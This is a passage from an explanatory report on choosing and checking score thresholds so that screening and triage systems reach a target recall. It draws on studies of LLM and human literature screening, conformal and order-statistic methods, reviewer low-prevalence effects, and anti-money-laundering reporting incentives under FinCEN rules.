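It seems natural to ask software to do at least as well as the people who would otherwise do the reviewing. Gilbert required a similar blind test from parties that relied entirely on human reviewers, with a sample of the same total size. Mitchell cited an earlier ruling against holding TAR to a higher standard than manual review. Using human review as the standard protects companies from demands for perfection, but the standard is low if the human reviewers miss a lot.

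*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) measured how much people missed in a real review of research on the social meaning of gaze. A scoping review maps the research on a broad topic, and deciding what belongs in it can take considerable judgement. The lead reviewer screened 1,131 titles and abstracts, and four trained assistants divided the same records between them. Language models then screened all the records seven times, in March 2026. All the screeners used the same criteria and kept doubtful records for full reading. The lead reviewer later read 859 papers in full and judged 316 eligible.

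| Who screened | Eligible studies kept | All records kept for full reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1, files of about 100 records | 83.9% | 56.7% |
| Lead reviewer | 82.9% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.4, files of about 100, second run | 82.9% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4, files of about 100, first run | 82.6% | 43.6% |
| Four assistants | 82.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4, groups of ten | 79.7% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 3, files of about 100 | 77.2% | 63.1% |
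| GPT-5.4, all records at once | 66.8% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3, all records at once | 66.1% | 59.0% |
| Lead reviewer or assistants | 98.1% | 57.2% |
| Lead reviewer or GPT-5.4 (first run) | 97.2% | 57.3% |
| Either of the two matching GPT-5.4 runs | 87.3% | 48.5% |

GPT-5.4 met the standard of one human screener when it received the records in files of about 100. But neither the lead reviewer nor the assistants came near 95% recall alone. Only pairs did, and each pair kept every record that either member wanted to keep. GPT-5.4 did far worse when it received all the records at once, so a vendor's recall figure for a model may not hold if the buyer feeds it documents differently.

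A second run of the same model was a poor substitute for a second reviewer. The two matching GPT-5.4 runs missed 55 and 54 eligible studies. Both missed the same 40, compared with about nine if their misses had been unrelated. The lead reviewer missed 54 and the assistants missed 56, with only six in common. An organisation that compares software with people only on average recall won't notice this difference.

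These percentages are probably too high in absolute terms, because a study could count as eligible only if at least one of four screenings had kept it: the lead reviewer's, the assistants', the first GPT-5.4 run or the Gemini 3 run with files of about 100. Nobody knows how many eligible studies all four missed. The later model runs were at a disadvantage because they got no credit for finding studies the four had missed, and one of them did keep two records that, on a second look, deserved a full reading. The lead reviewer also decided which papers were eligible, which may have favoured that person's own screening.

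The comparison between the two best pairs is less affected, because both pairs were drawn entirely from those four screenings. Replacing the assistants with GPT-5.4 lost three of the 316 eligible studies and left almost the same number of papers to read. The assistants had screened for about 27 hours, while the model run needed perhaps 12 to 24 minutes of a person's attention. The assistants therefore worked roughly nine hours for each extra study they kept. The second human screening was still worthwhile for a team willing to work longer than that to avoid missing one study.

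## How can a threshold be set for a target recall and checked in use?

An organisation can find the threshold for its recall target using a set of confirmed positives and the scores the system gives them. It does not need to know what a miss costs, and the scores do not need to be calibrated.

### Setting the threshold from known positives

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect items that people have confirmed as positives. Leave out any that developers used to train the system, because a model usually scores its own training examples better than new ones.
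2. Score them with the exact version of the system that will go into use.
3. Put the scores in order.
4. Set the threshold low enough to flag the required share of them, with a margin for luck.
5. Test that threshold once, on other labelled items.

The margin in step 4 is necessary because a different set of positives would have had different scores. The simplest safe choice is to set the threshold at the lowest score in the set. Let s be the score that exactly 95% of all positives reach. A threshold above s has recall below 95%. The lowest of n known positives is above s only if all n are. Each has a 95% chance of being above s, so the chance that all n are is 0.95^n. With 59 known positives, that chance is 4.8%, so an organisation can set its threshold at the lowest score and be 95% confident that recall is at least 95%.

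For a recall target R and an acceptable chance δ of falling short, the organisation needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln R

At 95% confidence, 29 positives are enough for a target recall of 90%, and 299 are enough for 99%. The hypothetical penalty implies a target recall of about 97.4%, which requires 114 positives.

A threshold set at the lowest, second-lowest or tenth-lowest score among the positives (an order statistic) usually gives more recall than the target. With 59 positives, the lowest score gives 98.3% recall on average (59/60), and the last few points of recall require the most extra review. With more positives, the threshold can be higher at the same confidence, such as the second-lowest score with 93 positives or the tenth-lowest with 311.

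*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) derives the same rule for lawyers who read down a ranked list of documents, where their stopping point acts as the threshold. For 80% recall at 95% confidence, a team with a random sample of 14 relevant documents must keep reading until it finds all 14. With a sample of 457, it can stop after finding 380 (83%). For one category of documents in the paper's tests, the highest cost in 100 repetitions was 14 times as high with the minimum sample of 14 as with a sample of 30.

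A bigger sample doesn't always save money, though. In the rarest category that Lewis and colleagues discuss, about 0.24% of documents were relevant, so finding each one at random meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones, and the minimum sample was the cheapest. The invented organisation has a similar problem. At a prevalence of 0.5%, it would have to review about 11,800 random items to find 59 positives, which would cost $590,000.

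The lowest-score rule is also fragile. If someone wrongly labels a harmless item as positive and the system scores it 0.0001, the threshold drops to 0.0001.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a method that needs fewer positives but makes a weaker promise. Applied to misses, it picks the highest threshold at which

(misses among the n known positives + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

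where α is the acceptable miss rate. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next positive is a miss. With 59 positives and an α of 5%, the threshold can leave two of them unflagged, since 3/60 is 5%. It therefore sits at the third-lowest score.

For a recall target of 95%, the guarantee is that the miss rate averages no more than 5% across all the sets of positives the organisation might have collected. The threshold it sets from the one set it did collect may miss more than 5%, as the table shows.

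| Method | Known positives | Threshold set at | Average recall | Chance that recall is below 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order statistic | 59 | lowest score | 98.3% | 4.8% |
| Order statistic | 93 | second-lowest | 97.9% | 5.0% |
| Order statistic | 311 | tenth-lowest | 96.8% | 5.0% |
| Conformal | 19 | lowest score | 95.0% | 38% |
| Conformal | 59 | third-lowest | 95.0% | 43% |

Average recall is the right measure if every miss costs the same, because total cost then depends only on the long-run number of misses. It is a poor basis for setting a threshold if the organisation faces a large penalty when recall falls below some level. That organisation sets one threshold and keeps using it, so a 43% chance of being under the target is far too high.

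*OraRefer* (Mukherjee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on smartphone photographs of 714 dental patients, 381 of whom had oral cancer or a condition that can lead to it. Both thresholds were set for 90% recall, using about 60 known positives at a time. The order-statistic threshold caught 95.0% of the patients with disease and the conformal one 90.6%, but the order-statistic threshold also flagged 39% of the other patients, against about 21% for the conformal one. The order-statistic threshold, which has the stronger guarantee, therefore caught about 17 more patients with disease and flagged about 61 more patients for a needless examination.

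Conformal risk control works only for an error measure that cannot get worse as the threshold falls. The miss rate meets this condition, but the share of flagged items that are false alarms can rise or fall. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, a 2026 paper, extends the guarantees to measures of that kind.

 That paper applies them, for example, to false alarms in software that outlines tumours.

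An organisation also has to calibrate on positives alone, because a system can meet a target over all items while missing many of the positives. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used models that predict whether lung-cancer patients will die within two years, as 28 of their 123 patients did. When they calibrated one model on all the patients, its predictions included the true outcome for 91% of them, in line with the 90% target. But of the patients who died, the system released 39% without any human review. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a system could miss every positive and still meet a 90% guarantee over all items.

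Calibrating on the deaths separately cut that 39% to 1.7%, but only by sending 96% of all patients to review. The method needs at least nine positives to target a 10% miss rate, and the calibration sets contained about seven on average.

### When known positives don't resemble future ones

Both methods assume that the known positives resemble a random sample of the positives the system will face. Most organisations get their known positives from their own review queue, which breaks the assumption. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the general problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. Medical statisticians have long studied a similar problem called verification bias, in which only some patients get the definitive test.

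Suppose the invented organisation has been using a threshold of 0.10 and takes its 59 positives from the 450 it caught. All of them score at least 0.10, so the new threshold can't be lower than the old one. The calculation gives 95% recall with 95% confidence, but true recall can't exceed 90% and averages 88.5%. If the organisation resets its threshold this way every year, recall falls to about 83% after five resets, while the calculation still gives 95% each time.

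The bias can also get into the model. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that investigates only the claims it considers most likely to be fraudulent. In their example, the insurer kept picking the same kind of claim, and after 1,000 investigations its model had settled on the wrong values. When the insurer instead picked claims at random, with chances proportional to their predicted probability of fraud, the model settled on the right ones. This was a simple model with two claim characteristics, but an institution can apply the remedy in practice by giving every item some known chance of review.

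Positives found outside the queue, such as through criminal investigations or customer complaints, depend less on the old threshold, but they still over-represent the kinds of crime that someone noticed.

Offenders who adapt are harder to deal with. If one in ten future launderers uses a new route that the system scores close to zero, recall falls from 95% to 85.5%, and old cases will not reveal the drop, however many are tested. The method from Angelopoulos and colleagues can correct for a change in the mix of items by reweighting the old ones, but only if the organisation knows what changed.

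Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past records alone can't rule out such a change. Two versions of today could have identical records up to this morning, yet every payment the bank is about to approve automatically could be honest in one and fraudulent in the other. Any method that uses only the records gives the same answer in both, so the organisation has to assume some limit on how fast things change.

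A recall guarantee for positives overall also doesn't cover each type. If payments through small building firms make up 4% of positives, a threshold with 95% recall could miss all of them. The organisation needs 59 known positives of that type to get the same assurance for it.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

Hossen, Mistry and Kamal built a cheap system that screens knitted fabric for defects (*Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge*, 2026). They tested it on 249 images, 20 of which showed a defect. The system flagged all 20, along with 113 of the 229 images of good fabric (49.3%).

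However, Hossen and colleagues chose the threshold on those same 249 images in order to catch the defects. Even a system that scored images at random could flag all 20 if its threshold were low enough. They list this reuse of the images first among their limitations.

If the threshold had been set exactly at the lowest of the 20 scores, its recall on new fabric would average about 95% (20/21), not 100%. A proper test would have used fresh images, and more than 20 of them. A system with 86% recall has about a 5% chance of flagging all 20 defects, so even a perfect result on 20 fresh images would support only about 86% recall.

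The team had also calculated a threshold 7.7 times higher, designed to flag about 1% of good fabric, but didn't measure how many defects it would catch, so nobody knows whether the 49.3% was necessary. They also set the threshold on a 32-bit version of the model and deployed a 16-bit version without checking that it flagged the same images, although even a small software change can shift scores relative to a fixed threshold.

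*TRUST* (2026), on breast cancer screening, follows the better practice of testing thresholds on separate cases. It used 20% of cases to choose thresholds for 95% and 98% recall, then applied each once, unchanged, to the other 80%. It chose the highest threshold that met the target on the first group, which leaves no margin for sampling error. With 100 cancers in that group and a 95% target, true recall would average about 94%. The separate test gives the organisation a chance to detect this shortfall. If the organisation also adjusts the scores for a change in prevalence, it needs a third set of labels for that, as Li and colleagues recommend.

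### Sampling below the threshold

Once the system is in use, below-threshold sampling lets the organisation estimate recall. If a share q of the unflagged items are positives, a random sample of n contains none with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting that probability to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

By the rule of three, if a sample of n items contains no misses, the organisation can be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than about 3/n.

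At a threshold of 0.02, the invented organisation flags 490 positives and leaves 98,000 items unflagged. If its reviewers check 3,000 of the unflagged items and find no positives, 0.1% of all the unflagged items could still be positive, which would mean 98 missed positives. Recall could then be as low as 490 out of 588, or 83%.

| Clean sample | Missed positives it can't rule out | Recall it supports | Cost at $50 a review |
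| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 294 | 62.5% | $50,000 |
| 3,000 | 98 | 83% | $150,000 |
| 11,400 | 26 | 95% | $570,000 |

The option in the last row costs almost six times as much as reviewing all the flagged items. That cost might be worth paying to avoid a $20 million penalty, but not to prevent a few misses at $2,500 each.

These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every positive in the sample. If they recognise only 80%, the clean sample of 3,000 supports 80% recall rather than 83%. Mixing the sampled items into the ordinary queue without their scores guards against automation bias. To estimate combined recall, the organisation also needs a sample of dismissed items, as in the Broiler Chicken case.

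**Reviewers can find more missed positives by sampling more heavily near the threshold.** Of the ten positives that the organisation misses at a threshold of 0.02, eight are among the 4,000 items that score between 0.001 and 0.02, and two are among the 94,000 items below 0.001. A simple random sample of 3,000 would include about 122 items from the upper group and contain 0.3 positives on average. If reviewers instead took 900 items from the upper group and 2,100 from the lower one, they would find about 1.8 on average.

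To estimate the total, the organisation weights each positive by the size of its group divided by the number of items sampled from it. A positive from the upper group counts as 4.4 positives (4,000/900), and one from the lower group counts as about 45. The estimate is also more precise, with a standard error of about 11 missed positives instead of 18.

However, a clean result gives slightly less assurance than before, because finding no positives in a sample of 2,100 items from the lower group can't rule out 134 positives in that group. A type of crime the system has never learned to recognise would also end up there.

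### What to do when the sample contains positives

Finding a positive in the sample doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong. The invented organisation has 98% recall at a threshold of 0.02, yet a random sample of 11,400 items would contain at least one of its ten missed positives about 71% of the time. If the sample contains one positive, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7, or 6.3 if it contains two. One positive in 11,400 items shows only that recall is likely to be at least 92%, although the best estimate is still 98%.

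The organisation first has to deal with the item itself, which for a bank may mean filing a report. A regulator may also treat high yields below the threshold as a reason to suspect similar items, as Merrill Lynch found. The organisation should then search the stored records for others of the same type. If the positives have something in common, a new rule or a corrected score will probably help more than a lower threshold. If they are a mixed group that scored just below the threshold, lowering it is the natural fix.

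After making a change, the organisation needs a new sample to test it. Drawing samples until one comes back clean is not a test, and Lewis and colleagues criticise lawyers for a version of this in which they resume the review after each failed sample. If the organisation's recall were really 90%, with 54 missed positives, a sample of 3,000 would come back clean 19% of the time. With five attempts and no changes, the organisation would have about a 64% chance of getting a clean sample.

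### How long the evidence lasts

An organisation could spread its 11,400 reviews over a year, at 950 a month, but by December the January results would be almost a year old. To account for this, Deng adds an allowance to the estimated error rate. The allowance is the fastest rate of change the organisation thinks plausible, multiplied by the average age of its evidence.

A larger allowance for change can sharply reduce how much the system automates. In a test on e-commerce payments, the system could approve a payment automatically only if the evidence showed that no more than 2% of such approvals were fraudulent. With no allowance for change, it handled 84.4% of payments automatically. Assuming the fraud rate could rise each day by 1% of that limit (0.02 percentage points) cut this to 53.0%, and assuming 2.5% cut it to 5.4%. But in simulations where risk had drifted above the limit, a method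 that assumed no drift approved unsafe automation in up to 99.96% of trials, compared with about 4% when the allowance was correct.

Checking more payments at random can also reduce total work. When reviewers checked 5% at random, they had to look at 27.0% of all payments, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Checking 10% at random lowered the total to 23.2%, while checking 30% raised it to 37.6%.

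Deng's limit applies to the share of approved payments that are fraudulent. This is the same measure as elusion in document review, and like elusion it can be low even when recall is poor. About 1.4% of the automatically approved payments were fraudulent, well under the limit, but those payments contained roughly a third of all the fraud. An organisation with a recall target has to convert the limit into recall before relying on it.

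### Using two thresholds

Some organisations let the system act alone on the highest scores as well as the lowest. A bank might approve payments below one threshold, block those above another, and send the rest to a reviewer.

The cost formula extends to this case. Suppose reviewers are perfect, a review costs c, and wrongly blocking an honest payment costs W. Blocking without a review saves c but has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, so it is cheaper when

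p > 1 − c/W

If a review costs $50 and a wrongful block costs $200, the upper threshold is 0.75. If a miss costs $2,500, the lower threshold is still 0.02, and people review everything between the two.

In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) search for the best pair of thresholds within a fixed review budget. In one of their simulations, the highest F1 achievable by reviewing 20% of items was about 0.93, and further reviews brought diminishing gains. Their framework assumes calibrated scores and perfect reviewers. It also shows that reviewing the items scored closest to 0.50 maximises accuracy. This approach is right only if a missed item and a false alarm cost the same, and on a tight budget it would leave a payment that scored 0.07 unreviewed.

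The framework's stated objective is to maximise the expected number of true positives within the budget, which the system could do by marking every item as positive and using no reviewers. The simulations avoid this by keeping the upper threshold at 0.50 or above and using F1, which takes false alarms into account. Muric and Minton report an F1 above 0.985 on a real record-matching system with under 3% of pairs reviewed. They had no true labels for those pairs, so they calculated that figure from the system's own scores, assuming the scores were right.

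It is safer to set both thresholds from labelled data. Mukherjee and colleagues set one from the scores of patients with disease, to limit how many of them the system sent to routine care. They set the other from the scores of patients without disease, to limit how many of them it referred without a clinician's review. The system referred 29% of all patients directly, sent 39% to a clinician and returned 32% to routine care. The patients returned to routine care included 5.1% of those with disease, close to the intended 5%.

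A middle band helps only if the system's mistakes tend to fall inside it. In *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026), a system examined 43 snapshots of computer memory for malware and could defer the uncertain ones. It deferred only two, because few scores happened to fall in the band. It got only 22 of the other 41 right and passed 14 infected snapshots as probably harmless. Its scores were barely better than chance.

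In *A Tale of Two Thresholds*, Nowak, Opalek and colleagues had more success with thresholds that adapt to the scores. They simulated one person and one model screening medical studies, with the options to include a study, exclude it or postpone the decision. They tuned the method on 60 Cochrane reviews and tested it on another 100. With realistic human errors, recall stayed at 95% or more, and only 2% to 3% of records remained postponed. When they trained the model on random labels, recall was 97.5% and 12.6% of records were postponed, so a useless model led to more work for people.

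It failed when the simulated person tended to agree with the model. Recall dropped below 90%, but disagreements and postponements stayed low, so a manager relying on those two figures would have missed the problem.

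## What harm does a threshold set too low do?

A lower threshold never flags fewer positives, but the organisation gains only if someone recognises them. Combined recall is the product of two rates:

combined recall = system recall × reviewer detection

Reviewer detection, r in the cost formula, is the share of flagged positives that reviewers recognise. Suppose the invented organisation's reviewers detect 95% at a threshold of 0.10. The system flags 450 of the 500 positives and reviewers recognise about 428 of them, so combined recall is 85.5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raises system recall from 90% to 98% but doubles the queue, which adds $50,000 in review costs. If reviewers detect less than about 87% of the positives in the longer queue (0.855/0.98), the organisation finds fewer positives than it did at 0.10.

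| Reviewer detection | Combined recall at 0.10 | Combined recall at 0.02 | Combined recall at 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 85.5% | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 88.2% | 89.6% |
| 85% | 76.5% | 83.3% | 84.7% |

Low-scoring positives may be harder to recognise, as they were in the breast-screening study, but that alone can't reduce the total number caught. If reviewers recognised only 64% of the 40 extra positives and still caught 95% of the original 450, they would find about 26 more. The total falls only if the longer queue makes reviewers miss positives they would have caught in the shorter one. In this example, reviewers' detection rate for the original 450 would have to drop from 95% to about 89% to cancel the gain.

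Even if reviewers consistently detect 95% of the positives they see, an organisation using a threshold of 0.02 has about a 70% chance of failing the hypothetical supervisor's test, compared with 1.6% if its reviewers were perfect. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 still leaves a 45% chance of failing. Keeping the risk below 5% requires 97.4% recall. At a threshold of 0.02, reviewers would have to detect 99.4% of the positives they see to reach that level.

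### Do people miss more when positives are rare?

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and the evidence for it is strong in visual search. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the prevalence of targets in an artificial baggage-screening task from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have found the effect with mammograms, skin lesions, driving hazards and plain letters on a screen.

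*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent finding that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before answering "present", which increases misses and usually reduces false alarms. People don't seem to get much worse at telling targets from harmless objects. A leading account adds that they also stop searching sooner, and eye-tracking studies support this. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

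Training doesn't remove the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that radiologists and airport security officers show it too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but those figures include misses from every cause, so they don't show how many of them rarity causes.

Targets are also much rarer in the experiments than in a typical triage queue. A reviewer sees only flagged items, so the relevant prevalence is the queue's precision. In the invented organisation, that is 45% at a threshold of 0.10, 24.5% at 0.02 and 8.3% at 0.001. Without triage it would be 0.5%, so even at the lowest of these thresholds, targets are about 17 times as common among the items reviewers see.

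Caruso and colleagues gathered 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a prevalence of 1% to 30% with one of 40% to 60%. The two prevalences differed by 25 to 48 percentage points. Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.02 changes the queue's precision by about 20 points, less than the difference in any of these comparisons, so it would be a mistake to apply Wolfe's fourfold increase to that change. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 is more worrying because it would put the queue's prevalence at 10% or below, where untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets.

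None of these experiments measured transaction review or document review, so their results may not apply there. A baggage screener or experimental subject glances at a picture and answers, while a bank analyst may spend an hour on a customer's history and follow a list of required checks, which makes it harder to give up early. A lawyer marking hundreds of emails a day is probably closer to the screener. An organisation should therefore measure how often its own reviewers miss something by sampling the items they dismiss.

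**Feedback may matter more than the type of item.** Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and blood-cell images in which rarity made people more reluctant to say "present", but only when they were told whether each answer was right. The blood-cell study found this in both experts and novices. When people sort items into categories without feedback, rarity can instead lead them to count more and more borderline items as positives, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change.

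Bank analysts rarely find out whether a customer they cleared was a criminal. On this evidence, a queue full of harmless customers might lead them to report ordinary behaviour as suspicious rather than miss more launderers. A document reviewer whose supervisor corrects each decision is closer to the experiments with feedback. Applying the experiments to these jobs is a guess, because the tasks are different.

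### When most of the alarms are false

Alarm fatigue is a related problem. People who have answered many false alarms start to respond slowly or carelessly, or stop responding. The usual example is a hospital ward where monitors beep all day.

The visual-search experiments are only indirect evidence for this. They test what happens when most items are harmless, but participants must answer every trial, so they can look and see nothing but can't ignore the queue altogether, as a reviewer can. They also haven't been told that a system has already flagged the item. U.S. Bank left nearly all of its wire-transfer alerts unread in June 2013, but the published findings point to a staff shortage rather than a loss of trust in the alerts.

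The difference affects how a manager can fix the problem. Training and feedback might help reviewers who look carefully but need too much evidence. If reviewers are closing alerts without reading them, they will spend less time on each one, and the records may show this.

### A longer queue delays the real cases

False alarms also take up time that true positives are waiting for. In the simplest queueing model, items arrive at random and a team works through them in order. The average time from flag to decision, in years, is

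1 / (reviews the team can do in a year − items flagged in a year)

Suppose the invented organisation's team can do 2,100 reviews a year. At a threshold of 0.10, there are 1,000 flags a year and the average delay is 1/1,100 of a year, or about eight hours. At 0.02, there are 2,000 flags and the average delay is 1/100 of a year, or 3.65 days. Doubling the number of flags makes the delay 11 times as long because the team has almost no spare capacity to absorb a busy week.

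At a threshold of 0.001, the system flags 6,000 items in the first year, and the team reviews only 2,100 of them, or 35%. If the team takes them in order of arrival, it reaches about 174 of the 498 flagged positives, whereas at a threshold of 0.10 it reaches all 450 flagged positives. An item that arrives at the end of that year joins a backlog of 3,900 and waits almost two years.

Cai and Zychlinski, in *When AI Is Not Enough*, built a more detailed model for radiology. AI sorts each scan into a suspected-positive or suspected-negative queue, and a group of radiologists reads both. Each queue contains some of the AI's mistakes, and patients may leave if they wait too long. The model also allows for an anchoring effect, in which the AI's initial classification influences the radiologist, so correcting a wrong diagnosis takes longer than confirming a right one. A false alarm then takes longer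 to read than the same healthy patient's scan would have taken in the other queue.

Their scheduling rule starts with an index, the cost of waiting multiplied by the speed of review and divided by the rate at which patients leave. They adjust it for the AI's error rates and the benefit of correcting its mistakes. A stronger anchoring effect can change which queue should come first, and in extreme cases a department might do better without AI triage. These results come from mathematics and simulation, not from use in a hospital.

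Radiologists in this model eventually read every scan, unless the patient leaves, so a low score only means a longer wait. In a bank, an item that scores below the threshold usually gets no review. The bank's review queue is therefore best compared with the model's suspected-positive queue, and false alarms lengthen both.

Delays in review cause problems for a bank whether it holds flagged payments or lets them through and reviews them later. Holding a payment makes an honest customer wait, while letting it through gives a launderer a few extra days to move the money.

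### How more reports can carry less information

Reviewers may also report cases they are unsure about to the authorities. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled a bank that pays a heavy fine for failing to report laundering but nothing for reporting an honest customer.

The model follows a single transaction through these steps:

1. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction. If it does, it receives a signal, high or low, which is right more often than not but never certain.
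2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs money.
3. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government proves laundering and the bank didn't report it, the bank pays a fine.

A bank with a low signal compares the cost of a report with the expected fine for staying silent. It files if

fine > cost of a report / (chance of laundering given a low signal × chance that the government finds out)

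The figures in this example are invented. One transaction in ten is laundering, the signal is right 90% of the time, a report costs $50 and monitoring costs $1. For simplicity, the government uncovers the truth with a probability equal to its estimate that the transaction is laundering. After a low signal, that estimate is about 1.2%, so the chance that an unreported transaction leads to a fine is 1.2% of 1.2%, or about one in 6,700. A fine above roughly $336,000 therefore makes the bank report everything.

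| | Bank reports only high signals | Bank reports everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of transactions reported | 18% | 100% |
| Share of reported transactions that are laundering | 50% | 10% |
| Share of laundering the government proves | 45% | 10% |

The government would achieve the 10% in the last row without any reports. Reporting everything is worse than reporting nothing, because the bank still pays for monitoring and paperwork. Fines that are too low also fail to produce useful reports, because they give the bank no reason to monitor. In the example, fines from about $9,100 to $336,000 produce useful reports.

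Takáts concludes that fines should be lower when laundering does more harm, because the government will then investigate harder and be more likely to uncover each unreported case. Takáts also concludes that charging banks a fee for each report could help, since every report dilutes the value of the others. In the example, a $50 fee doubles the highest workable fine to about $672,000. Cheaper reporting lowers that limit. If software cut the cost of a report to $5, a fine above about $34,000 would make the bank report everything. Takáts warned in 2006 that technology might have this effect.

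The result depends heavily on the assumption that the only information in a report is that the bank filed it. Real reports also describe the activity, and investigators can search them. If banks also rated how suspicious each case was, weak reports would do much less damage because investigators could start with the strong ones. Takáts answers that a short report can't convey everything the bank knows locally, and that nobody can check the bank's impression afterwards. That is reasonable, but it supports only some dilution, not the complete loss of information in the extreme case.

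In Takáts's model, a bank also pays a fine for a single missed transaction. Takáts acknowledges that regulators officially penalise poor procedures, but argues that they judge those procedures by whether the bank reported what later looked suspicious.

### Evidence on crying wolf

Takáts's evidence comes from US trends. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of suspicious activity reports (SARs) from banks and similar institutions rose by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering were roughly stable. In 2005 FinCEN worried that firms were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

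These trends fit the model but are a weak test of it. The attacks of September 2001 changed what prosecutors worked on, as well as what banks reported. The prosecution figures cover only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they would leave out a drug or fraud case that began with a good report. Estimates of total laundering are too rough to show that it was constant.

Italian data allow a better test, because researchers could see what individual banks did. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authority then intervened. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, which counts against a simple version of crying wolf. But banks might react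 differently to a billion-dollar fine than to an inspection.

dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about Italy. They studied the years 2009 to 2012, after Italy told banks to use their judgement about risk instead of following standard criteria. They concluded that false reports had probably increased and missed cases had decreased. However, they inferred the fall in missed cases from their theoretical model, since nobody observes the cases that banks miss. They also cite earlier work in which the same change of approach reduced over-reporting in the Netherlands and improved the quality of reports.

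The evidence shows that pressure increases reporting. It also seems to make reports less useful in some countries and under some kinds of pressure but not others, and the US evidence is too confounded to settle the question.

### What happens to the customer

Takáts mentions one well-known case, in which a report wrongly linked Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, to money laundering. Ordinary customers who are wrongly flagged notice that a payment is late, that the bank is asking where their money came from, or that it has closed their account.

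In the invented organisation, lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.02 increases the harmless items in the queue from 550 to 1,510. If reviewers wrongly freeze the account for one in ten of these items, wrongful freezes rise from 55 to 151. At a threshold of 0.001, there are 550 wrongful freezes. One of the extra harmless items could be the building firm's $8,200 payment. Even if the reviewer clears it, the supplier may not deliver the roof tiles until the money arrives.

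Customers have had trouble finding out why this happens, partly because banks aren't allowed to reveal that they have filed a SAR. In September 2026 FinCEN and the banking regulators issued a joint statement on what banks may say. Morrison Foerster explain that a bank can tell a customer that a delay, restriction or closure may relate to suspected fraud, and can ask what a transaction is for. The law already allowed this, but customers can now expect a better explanation. They still can't challenge a report without knowing that it exists.

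Closing accounts has also become a risk for the institution. In 2025 the president ordered regulators to identify banks that had engaged in "politicized or unlawful debanking" and to take action, including fines. The order covers restrictions based on a customer's political or religious beliefs or lawful business activity. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) adds that federal prosecutors reportedly sent subpoenas to several of the largest banks in June, asking for the names of customers and the reasons for closing their accounts. A bank whose false alarms fall mainly on one lawful trade may have to explain why, even though an honest screening mistake isn't political debanking.

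The cost formula can include this harm. In the earlier example, where a miss costs $2,500 and reviewers are right 90% of the time, increasing the cost of a wrongful freeze from $200 to $2,000 raises the best threshold from about 0.031 to about 0.10. An organisation that counts only staff time as the cost of a false alarm will set its threshold too low.

### What FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would change

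FinCEN's proposed rule is meant to reduce some of this defensive effort. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it would require firms to put more attention and resources into higher-risk customers and activities than lower-risk ones. Auditors and examiners would be expected not to replace a bank's reasonable judgement with their own. Gibson Dunn quote the proposal as ruling out "regulatory second-guessing" of reasonable decisions about resources.

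Enforcement would focus on significant or systemic failures, and banking regulators would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant supervisory action over a bank's anti-money-laundering programme. When deciding whether to act, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank had provided highly useful information to law enforcement, and whether it used tools such as AI that demonstrated the programme's effectiveness.

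This is close to one of Takáts's suggestions, a "safe harbor" in which banks that report well don't face fines for a time. Giving credit for useful information also makes weak reports a little less attractive. But the proposal doesn't make a bank pay for a false report, and a penalty for systemic failure can still be very large, as Bank of America's was in October.

How much filing would fall depends on whether banks believe examiners will behave differently. FinCEN (2026) notes that commenters on an earlier consultation said unclear or inconsistent expectations from examiners made it hard to prioritise. A compliance officer who remembers the old examinations may keep filing as before.

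A bank can shift effort towards high-risk customers without giving them a separate threshold. If a calibrated score already accounts for the customer's risk, a single threshold will flag more of the high-risk customers. Raising the threshold for low-risk customers as well would count their low risk twice, unless a miss among them also costs less. Separate thresholds make more sense where the scores leave out something the bank knows about the customer.

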